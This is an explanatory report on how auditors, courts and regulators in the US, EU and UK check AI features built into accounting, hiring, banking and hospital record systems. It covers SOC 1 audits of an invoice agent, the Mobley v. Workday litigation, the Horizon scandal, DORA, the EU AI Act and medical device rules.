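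Payroll is easier to check because each payslip has a right answer. A company can run a new payroll feature alongside the old calculation for two months and compare every employee's pay to the cent. After launch, it should look hardest for overpayments, since employees are more likely to report underpayments.

### How a financial audit reaches the vendor's system

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of a US-listed company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. A control is any step that prevents or catches an error, such as a second signature on a payment. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Managers must still make their assessment when they move the ledger to a vendor's servers.

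Customers' auditors cannot send their own staff into the vendor's data centre, so they rely on the SOC 1 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the vendor's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Customers' auditors generally want a Type 2.

The report also lists controls that the vendor expects each customer to operate, such as removing access for staff who leave and reviewing entries before posting. If a customer skips these steps, its accounts can be full of errors even when the vendor's report is clean. The customer's auditor therefore reads the report, tests the customer's own controls and checks a sample of transactions.

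Auditors can test automated controls less often than manual ones. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, lets them rely on an earlier test if the program has not changed and the controls over software changes still work. This makes sense for a rule that blocks any invoice more than 2% above the purchase order, because identical invoices get the same result. A language model may give different results for the same input, as the repeated chart summaries at Mount Sinai showed, so an auditor should treat an agent's coding more like a clerk's work and test it repeatedly.

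### An agent posts an invoice

Suppose a listed company pays $120,000 for a year of design software starting December 1, and its financial year ends on December 31. Only $10,000 belongs in this year's expenses. The other $110,000 is a prepayment, which the company should record as an asset. An AI agent in the ERP system reads the invoice, charges the full amount to software expenses and posts the entry. This year's profit is $110,000 too low, although the books still balance.

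| Control | Would it catch the error? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the purchase order | Probably not | The supplier, price and quantity are right |
| Manager's approval of the purchase | Probably not | The manager recognises the purchase and may never look at the account |
| Bank reconciliation | No | The right amount went to the right supplier |
| Comparison with the budget | Perhaps | Software costs are far above plan, if the budget spreads them by month |
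| Year-end check of prepayments against a list of contracts | Yes | The contract is on the list but not in the prepayments account |
| Human review of every agent entry above $50,000 | Yes, if the reviewer checks the account and dates | The reviewer sees a 12-month term charged to one month |

The prepayment check works only if staff start from the contracts. If they start from the entries in the prepayments account, they will find nothing wrong, because the missing entry is recorded elsewhere.

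The auditor may not care about a single error of this size. Auditors often set the amount that matters at around 5% of pre-tax profit, or $500,000 for a company that earns $10 million. But an agent that misreads one annual contract may misread them all, while a team of clerks would make mistakes too but probably not the same one every time. Five invoices with this error would make profit $550,000 too low, which is above the $500,000 threshold.

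A small random sample could easily miss the problem. Auditors often test about 25 items for a control that operates many times a day. If all 25 are right, the auditor can be 90% confident that the error rate is below about 9%. At a company with 40,000 invoices a year, about 3,500 could still be wrong. If only 300 of the 40,000 are annual contracts, the sample has about a one in six chance of including any of them. The auditor should draw an extra sample from invoices that cover more than one month, and from other types that need judgement, such as repairs that might count as improvements to a building.

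To trace the wrong posting, the auditor needs:

- the invoice and the contract
- the agent's original suggestion and the final entry
- the model version, instructions and posting limits in force that day
- the login the agent used, and the name of anyone who approved the entry
- any later correction

The agent's own written explanation is weak evidence, as it is when a language model gives reasons for refusing a loan.

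The agent needs its own login, with narrow permissions. Auditors must test journal entries for signs of fraud, and they often look for entries made at odd hours or by unusual users. If the agent posts under a clerk's name, hundreds of entries at 3 a.m. will seem to be the clerk's, and auditors could miss a fraudulent one among them. If the agent can add a supplier, post an invoice and release the payment, a forged invoice could be paid without any person seeing it.

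### Where a SOC 1 report can fall short

The vendor decides which services its SOC 1 report covers, so the report may not cover a new AI feature. Even if it does, the controls in the report mostly concern who can change the software and whether the software processes data completely. Like the reports that banks get on their core providers, a SOC 1 report usually does not measure the model's errors.

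If the vendor uses another company's language model, the report may exclude that company's controls. If the vendor does not treat changes to the model's instructions as software changes, those changes would bypass the controls that the auditor tested.

The period the report covers can also differ from the company's financial year. Suppose the report covers October to September, the company's year ends in December, and the vendor switches models in November. The report then does not cover the model that coded the last invoices of the year. For the remaining months, vendors often provide a letter stating that their controls have not changed significantly, but no auditor has tested that claim.

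A company can ask the vendor whether the report covers the feature by name, whether it includes the model's developer, and what the vendor counts as a change. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company has to rely on its own controls, such as reviewing large entries. That can be enough for a financial audit, which requires evidence that the accounts are right but not that every tool works correctly.

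### What the US audit regulator has said

The PCAOB has discussed AI more than it has written rules about it. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the board had fallen behind and called for clear guidance for audit firms on validating and documenting AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit* explains that the board's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not specifically address AI, so audit firms assume that the older standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly.

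These statements are mostly about the tools that auditors use. The invoice agent belongs to the company being audited, and an auditor who uses no AI would still have to test it. PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech on the work of one of the board's advisory groups, deals more directly with companies' own use of AI. It cites press reports that companies use generative AI to gather information for journal entries, and that some plan to have it write the first draft of their financial statements. The speaker asked how to keep a human "in the lead" and said the board must not wait and see.

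The board got new leadership in February 2026 and asked the public about its priorities. George Botic, its acting chair until that month, invited comments on whether to update the audit standards because of AI in financial reporting and audits, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*. In a later speech, PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, Botic called the growing use of AI both an opportunity and a concern. Dozens of comment letters put AI near the top of the list of risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). By summer the board was also seeking input on its research and standard-setting agendas, according to an American Accounting Association newsletter (2026).

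Auditors must still test the invoice agent even though there is no AI standard, because the existing standards on internal controls apply to anything that affects the accounts. But without an AI standard, each firm decides how many of the agent's entries to sample and which records to demand, and it can lower its fee by asking for less.

### The claim against Workday

Auditors at least have a SOC 1 report to start from, but a rejected job applicant usually does not know whether the employer used AI. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, has so far been the main public test of what applicants can find out and whom they can sue. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

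Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use its screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He says another job had the same requirements as the one he was already doing for that company as a contractor. He alleges that the tools were trained on biased data and put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

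An early-morning rejection suggests that software sent it, but doesn't show that the software used AI. An employer can set a fixed rule that rejects anyone who answers no to a question about a required licence. To tell whether AI or a fixed rule rejected the applicant, someone would need the employer's settings and the log for that application.

### When a vendor can be liable

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that US employment law does not cover it. Judge Rita Lin rejected most of that argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The main discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so anyone to whom employers delegate a traditional task, such as rejecting applicants, can be liable as their agent, whether they read CVs themselves or run a model.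 Lin distinguished such delegation from the use of software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way".

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable. That is a strong argument for covering vendors, though in practice bias in a trained model is more likely to be accidental.

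Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever its purpose. At that stage Lin had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true.

Workday may be more directly liable under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a June 22, 2026 ruling that lets the plaintiffs' state claims proceed. Under the ruling, Workday can be liable for its own conduct in California even if its customers are not liable, because the plaintiffs allege that it designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. The applicants need not live in California.

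### Which employers had the AI switched on

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The group, called a collective, covers applications since September 24, 2020. Its members have to opt in, unlike members of a class action. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a lenient standard, similar to asking whether the claim is plausible. Lin reasoned that everyone in the group shares the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, even if employers gave its ratings different weight.

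Workday argued that it does not recommend candidates. But it had told the plaintiffs that Candidate Skills Match compares an application with the job posting and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the score is pending or unavailable. Lin found that software can take part in a decision even if it does not make that decision alone.

Mobley and Workday next disputed whether the case covered HiredScore, another company's product that Workday had bought after Mobley sued. HiredScore includes Spotlight, which rates how well an application matches a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform, according to HR Dive, a news site for human resources staff. On July 29, 2025, Lin included HiredScore and required Workday to identify the customers that had enabled its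 AI features.

Workday did not want to reveal its full customer list. Under the plan in the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), it would give an outside administrator a list of employers that had turned on any of the three features. Applicants would name the companies they had applied to, and the administrator would check them against the list. The parties would then ask the employers what the software had recommended for each person who joined the lawsuit. At the final stage, the plaintiffs would have to show that the AI features had not recommended them.

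Producing this list of who was using which feature and when required a court order. An employer can avoid some of this trouble by recording the dates it turns each feature on or off and keeping every rating with the application. Those records could help an applicant prove discrimination, but they could also clear an employer whose recruiters never saw a rating.

### Where the case stands

In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. The federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). Workday and the plaintiffs then disagreed over whether an appeals court should review the question immediately (Mealey's, *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal*, 2026). If a higher court agreed with Workday, the federal age claim could end without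 anyone testing the software.

The plaintiffs asked the court in 2026 to certify class claims as well, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

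- For the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the AI scored them.
- Each employer makes its own decisions, so a court would have to examine them job by job.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causes.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

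By those numbers, fewer than one in five of the employers had a challenged feature switched on, which is a good reason not to infer discrimination from a long list of rejections. The low share is weaker evidence that the AI is fair, because the people who joined are those whom employers had mostly rejected, and an AI rating could still have lowered their chances at the 112. Finding out would require comparing ratings of older and younger applicants for the same jobs. The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

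### How an employer could test a hiring score

An employer can test its hiring software for age bias without waiting for the court. Suppose 400 people aged 40 or over and 600 younger people apply for one job. The software rates 60 of the older applicants (15%) and 150 of the younger ones (25%) as strong or good. The older group's rate is 0.6 of the younger group's. US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign for race and sex, and the same calculation works for age. With 1,000 applicants, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

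The older applicants might still have had fewer of the skills the posting asked for. The employer can check by removing the graduation year and oldest jobs from copies of the applicants' CVs and submitting them to a test system. If the ratings rise, the software is responding to signs of age. Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Such tools could still show this effect, because a model can respond to a graduation year without being trained to identify age.

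Employers often do not record applicants' ages, so they may have to estimate ages from CVs or ask applicants to volunteer them. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but those audits cover race and sex, so an employer could pass one and still have the age discrimination that Mobley alleges.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

Unchecked accounting software can badly harm the people who depend on it, even without AI. From 1999 the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran local branches had to cover any shortfall the software recorded, but could not inspect the underlying records to see whether cash was really missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the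 Law Gazette.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repealing this requirement because sound prosecutions might fail on a technicality. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could in theory challenge this presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence they needed.

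Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept maintaining that Horizon's data were accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

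The UK government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, acknowledging in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that Horizon had shown the presumption's limits. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, written after the inquiry's first volume, describes the presumption as still in force and calls for urgent reform. The rule has not yet changed, but GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a member of the House of Lords has since proposed an amendment and that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

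## Access and audit rights in European and UK law

The subpostmasters whom courts convicted on Horizon's evidence had no right to inspect the software. EU banks must now obtain that right from any technology supplier that supports their critical functions, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risk in finance that has applied since January 2025. The EU's AI Act will give hospitals and employers other protections, but its main duties for embedded features start only in December 2027 and August 2028.

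### What a European bank's contract must include

DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Its strictest contract terms apply to technology that supports a "critical or important" function, which a core banking platform clearly does. Article 30 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the text of DORA, requires the contract to include:

- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor
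- precise performance targets, so that the bank can tell when the service falls short
- notice of any development that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet those targets
- a transition period at the end, during which the supplier keeps the service running

A bank can use these terms to audit an AI feature. If the contract requires the platform's fraud model to catch at least 60% of fraud, the bank can demand corrective action when the model falls short. But DORA lets the bank and the supplier choose the targets. A contract that requires only 99.9% availability could also comply, even though a model could meet that target while missing half the fraud.

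The audit right has practical limits too. If 1,000 banks each spent three days a year auditing the same supplier, the supplier would have 12 audit teams on its premises every working day. DORA therefore lets a bank agree to other forms of assurance when an audit would affect other customers' rights. One of its implementing rules, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, also allows pooled audits. If the 1,000 banks formed groups of 50, the supplier would face 20 audits a year, totalling 60 days.

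An auditor can inspect only what the supplier has, which will not include the training records of another company's language model. The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical service, and the bank must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring that service. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with the law whatever its suppliers do.

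### The 19 critical suppliers

The EU's banking, insurance and securities markets authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They published the first list of critical suppliers on November 18, 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it.

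The 19 designated firms include several vendors of record systems. PwC Legal lists FIS, SAP, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, Oracle's Dutch subsidiary and Tata Consultancy Services, which also sells a core banking platform. Fiserv, Jack Henry, Workday and the Swiss core banking supplier Temenos are not on the list. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* describes the rest as mostly cloud providers, data centre operators and consultancies.

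Each supplier on the list has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities.

| What the overseer may do | What can follow if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|
| Order it to hand over documents, including contracts and details of its subcontractors | Daily penalty payments |
| Investigate it and inspect its premises | Daily penalty payments, and supervisors may make banks end their contracts |
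| Require reports on how it has acted on recommendations | Daily penalty payments |
| Recommend changes to security, contract terms or subcontracting | No penalty, but the overseer may name the supplier publicly and supervisors may restrict banks' use of the service |

The penalty can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover a day, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in all, which is roughly 0.5% of its annual turnover. A large company could therefore afford to refuse, though few would want the publicity.

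The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it will not. If the risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend all or part of a service. They must first weigh the disruption this would cause. Suspending one AI feature would be far more practical than suspending a whole core platform, which would close the bank.

An overseer is unlikely to reach that point over a model's mistakes, because DORA is about resilience. The overseer assesses security, availability, continuity, incident handling, data portability, the "quality" of services and similar matters, but the list does not mention accuracy. An overseer could still argue that a fraud model that is usually wrong is a poor service. The law's focus is reasonable, since outside suppliers were behind a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third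 parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). A model that keeps running while giving wrong answers would probably not count as a failure.

The overseer's powers are also limited outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators over US groups. The list of designated suppliers names FIS's US parent company. However, DORA bars EU firms from using a designated supplier from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

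OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining. A supplier can apply for designation and get a decision within six months. The overseer of FIS can already ask FIS what its AI partner, Anthropic, tells FIS about changes to the model.

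### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For an embedded feature, the provider is normally the record system vendor and the deployer is the customer.

| Task | Vendor (provider) | Bank, hospital or employer (deployer) |
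|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Writes a technical file for regulators and instructions for customers, including accuracy figures | Follows the instructions |
| Logs | Builds the system so that it records events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can override or stop it | Assigns trained people who have the authority to do so |
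| Data | Uses suitable data for training and testing | Makes sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Monitoring | Collects evidence of performance after launch | Watches the system in use and tells the vendor about problems |
| Danger | Corrects, withdraws or disables the system | Tells the vendor and the authorities, and suspends use |

Customers have no right to the technical file, but the accuracy figures in the instructions give them a benchmark for their own tests.

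A customer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system, for example when a hospital retrains a vendor's sepsis score on its own patients' data. If the vendor planned for local retraining when it assessed the system, the hospital probably remains a deployer. If not, the hospital could take on the vendor's duties, including the technical file, for a model it did not design. Before retraining, a hospital should get written confirmation from the vendor of whether its assessment covered local retraining.

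The Act's list of high-risk uses covers several embedded features, including those that rate job applicants, such as Workday's Candidate Skills Match. It also covers software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud model is therefore normally not high-risk, even if it runs on the same platform as a credit-scoring model that is, and even if it freezes thousands of accounts by mistake. Message-drafting tools and invoice agents are not on the list either.

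The EU has postponed these duties for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, through an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties start on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Both dates apply to vendors and customers, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

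### A credit score and a triage tool

Suppose the bank that found 171 defaults where its vendor's score had predicted 122 were in Europe. From December 2027, the vendor would have to state in its instructions how accurate the score is and when it may be unreliable. The bank would have to assess the score's effect on applicants' rights before first using it, and tell applicants that it uses the score. A refused applicant could ask the bank to explain the part the score played, much as a US applicant can under Regulation B.

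The vendor would assess its own compliance, with no outside body checking the score before sale. Six months of logs would also be too little for this bank, which needed two-year-old scores for its back-test. Other financial rules may require banks to keep records longer, but a contract should specify how long.

Some of these duties overlap with existing banking supervision. Clancy (2024), in *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, reported a policymaker's fear that the European Commission's new role would conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on model risk. The Act reduces the overlap by letting banks meet the monitoring duty through their existing governance rules and by normally making their financial supervisor the authority that enforces it. Both sets of rules still apply to the same score, but the bank should mostly deal with one supervisor.

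The date is less clear when an EHR vendor supplies software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which points to December 2027, but the software is probably also a medical device, which points to August 2028. A hospital that plans for the earlier date will be ready whichever date applies.

Once the duties apply, the hospital must suspend the tool if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger patients. The Act sets no error rate that triggers suspension. Suppose the vendor states in its instructions that the tool gives a low urgency rating to 5% of patients who later need intensive care. If the hospital reviews 200 such patients and finds that the tool rated 14 of them (7%) as low urgency, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it finds 24 (12%), chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the hospital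 would have a strong reason to suspend the tool.

It could probably hide the output and let the software keep calculating, because nobody would be using the scores. Michigan seems to have done this with its sepsis alerts. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the duty does not yet apply.

### Medical device law in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, already covers many predictive features. Software that only stores or displays a patient's record is not a device, but software that analyses the record to help diagnose or treat that patient usually is. As in the US, an EHR can therefore contain both kinds of software. But EU law has no equivalent of the FDA's review condition, so a vendor cannot avoid the regulation by showing doctors how the software reached a recommendation.

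The law's Rule 11 sorts software that informs diagnosis or treatment by how much harm a wrong decision could do.

| Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration, or a need for surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

A sepsis alert is likely to be class IIb or III, although a vendor might argue for IIa by stressing that a clinician makes the decision. Above class I, the vendor needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the vendor's documentation and quality system. The ten-year heart risk score that the FDA stopped regulating in January 2026 would still be at least class IIa in the EU.

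Some older software can stay on sale without this certificate until the end of 2028, if the vendor applied for one in time and has not significantly changed the design. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to put some software in lower classes.

A certificate covers named products and purposes, so an EHR vendor may have one certified feature alongside several uncertified ones. A hospital can ask for the declaration of conformity for each predictive feature, including Epic's sepsis score. It can then look beside the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, for a four-digit number identifying the notified body. If there is no number, the vendor has probably declared the software class I, and the hospital should ask why if the software is a sepsis alert.

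A certificate does not replace a local test. All the hospitals in the tests of Epic's sepsis score described earlier are American. If doctors at a Dutch hospital order lactate tests less often than doctors in Michigan, a model trained on American orders could score their patients too low. Retraining on Dutch records might fix this, but it could change who counts as the provider.

### The UK's separate rules

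The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its closest match to DORA's oversight is the critical third parties regime. Under this regime, the Treasury designates suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them.

The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Microsoft and Oracle sell ERP systems, but SAP, FIS and Fiserv are not among the designated companies. Oversight covers only specific systemic services, so designating Oracle does not by itself bring the invoice-coding feature in its ERP system under supervision.

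The regulators can set and enforce rules for these suppliers, gather information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). They can also require scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. As in the EU, the purpose is to prevent one supplier's failure from stopping many firms at once.

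The PRA sets out what it expects of UK banks on model accuracy in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and these are mostly large banks. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model is wrong. Under the statement, a bank should make sure that a vendor's model meets the standards it applies to its own models, and should validate its own use of the vendor's model.

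SS1/23 is broader than the US guidance of April 2026 in ways that matter for new features. Its definition of a model includes methods with non-numerical output, so a language model that reads loan applications would probably count. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to important rule-based tools, which the US definition excludes. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework.

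NHS England's 2025 guidance covers AI scribes, which the FDA's guidance barely covers. A tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the visit probably is, and the NHS expects it to be registered as at least class I. That is a low bar, because manufacturers of class I devices declare their own compliance.

Hospitals have more duties under the guidance. Under NHS safety standards, the supplier and the organisation using the tool must each assess the clinical hazards and keep a safety case, with a clinician responsible for it. Clinicians must check each note, and the organisation may still be liable for errors. A hospital that follows the guidance must consider, before launch, how a wrong note could hurt a patient, but it does not have to measure how many notes are wrong.

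### Who may inspect, test and stop a feature

An EU bank must have the right to audit its core provider, while a US bank has only the rights it negotiates. The legal duty strengthens the EU bank's negotiating position, because a provider that refuses the clause cannot lawfully supply the bank's critical functions. US regulators have an advantage in one respect, since the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine a provider's work for a bank without first designating the provider. The EU's overseers have direct powers over only 19 suppliers, although national supervisors can use the audit clause in a bank's contract to inspect others. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that supervisors on both sides have asked banks about AI agents and Chinese-built models.

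The AI Act puts most of the testing on the vendor, who must show evidence of accuracy before sale. The customer must monitor a high-risk feature but has no explicit duty to run a full local validation first. Nonbinding US guidance for banks puts the testing on the bank that buys the software. US hospitals have no general federal duty to test a vendor's model, and European hospitals will have no clear duty either. European hospitals will receive accuracy figures for high-risk features, however, while US hospitals will lose their right to the source attributes on December 28.

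Europe has clearer rules than the US on stopping a feature. Under the AI Act, the customer must suspend a dangerous high-risk system, and national authorities will be able to order its withdrawal from the market. DORA also lets authorities make banks suspend a supplier's service. In the US, the FDA can act against a medical device and bank regulators can issue orders to a bank or its provider, but no general federal rule requires a hospital or bank to turn off a feature that has become dangerous, though it may do so to avoid being sued. Most of Europe's advantage will not take effect until December 2027.

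### Objections on cost and delay

Suppliers and banks object to paying for several layers of checks. Someone who wrote to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, called DORA's phrase "unrestricted rights of access" "very troublesome" and suggested that it conflicts with another EU rule. The wording is broad, but the allowance for pooled audits and other forms of assurance resolves much of the practical complaint.

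Suppliers on the EU list pay the full cost of their oversight, in proportion to turnover, and can pass it on to customers. The UK has not decided who will pay and is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If overseeing one supplier cost €5 million a year and the supplier passed all of it on to 1,000 banks, each would pay €5,000. That is probably less than a bank would spend on sending its own auditors for three days, but the banks save nothing if they all still send them.

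The complaint about duplication is fairer, because Amazon, Bloomberg, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are on both the EU and UK lists, in some cases through different subsidiaries. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, told Wraight's outlet that "a coherent global approach will be key". The EU and UK authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on oversight in January 2026, which could let them share inspection results.

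The best argument for postponing the AI Act is that the technical standards were not ready. Without them, vendors would have had to guess how much testing and documentation was enough, which would have been hardest for small vendors. The extra time should let the EU's standards bodies finish their work, according to Data Protection Report.

But the delay also enlarges the group of systems that escape the new duties. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment has clarified it. These systems stay outside the main duties until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could release a credit score in November 2027 and sell it for years under the old rules, which would give the vendor a reason to avoid improving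 it. Frequent updates will bring many features under the Act sooner, if customers or regulators can tell which changes were significant. A bank can make that easier by asking the vendor now to record and date every change to the model.
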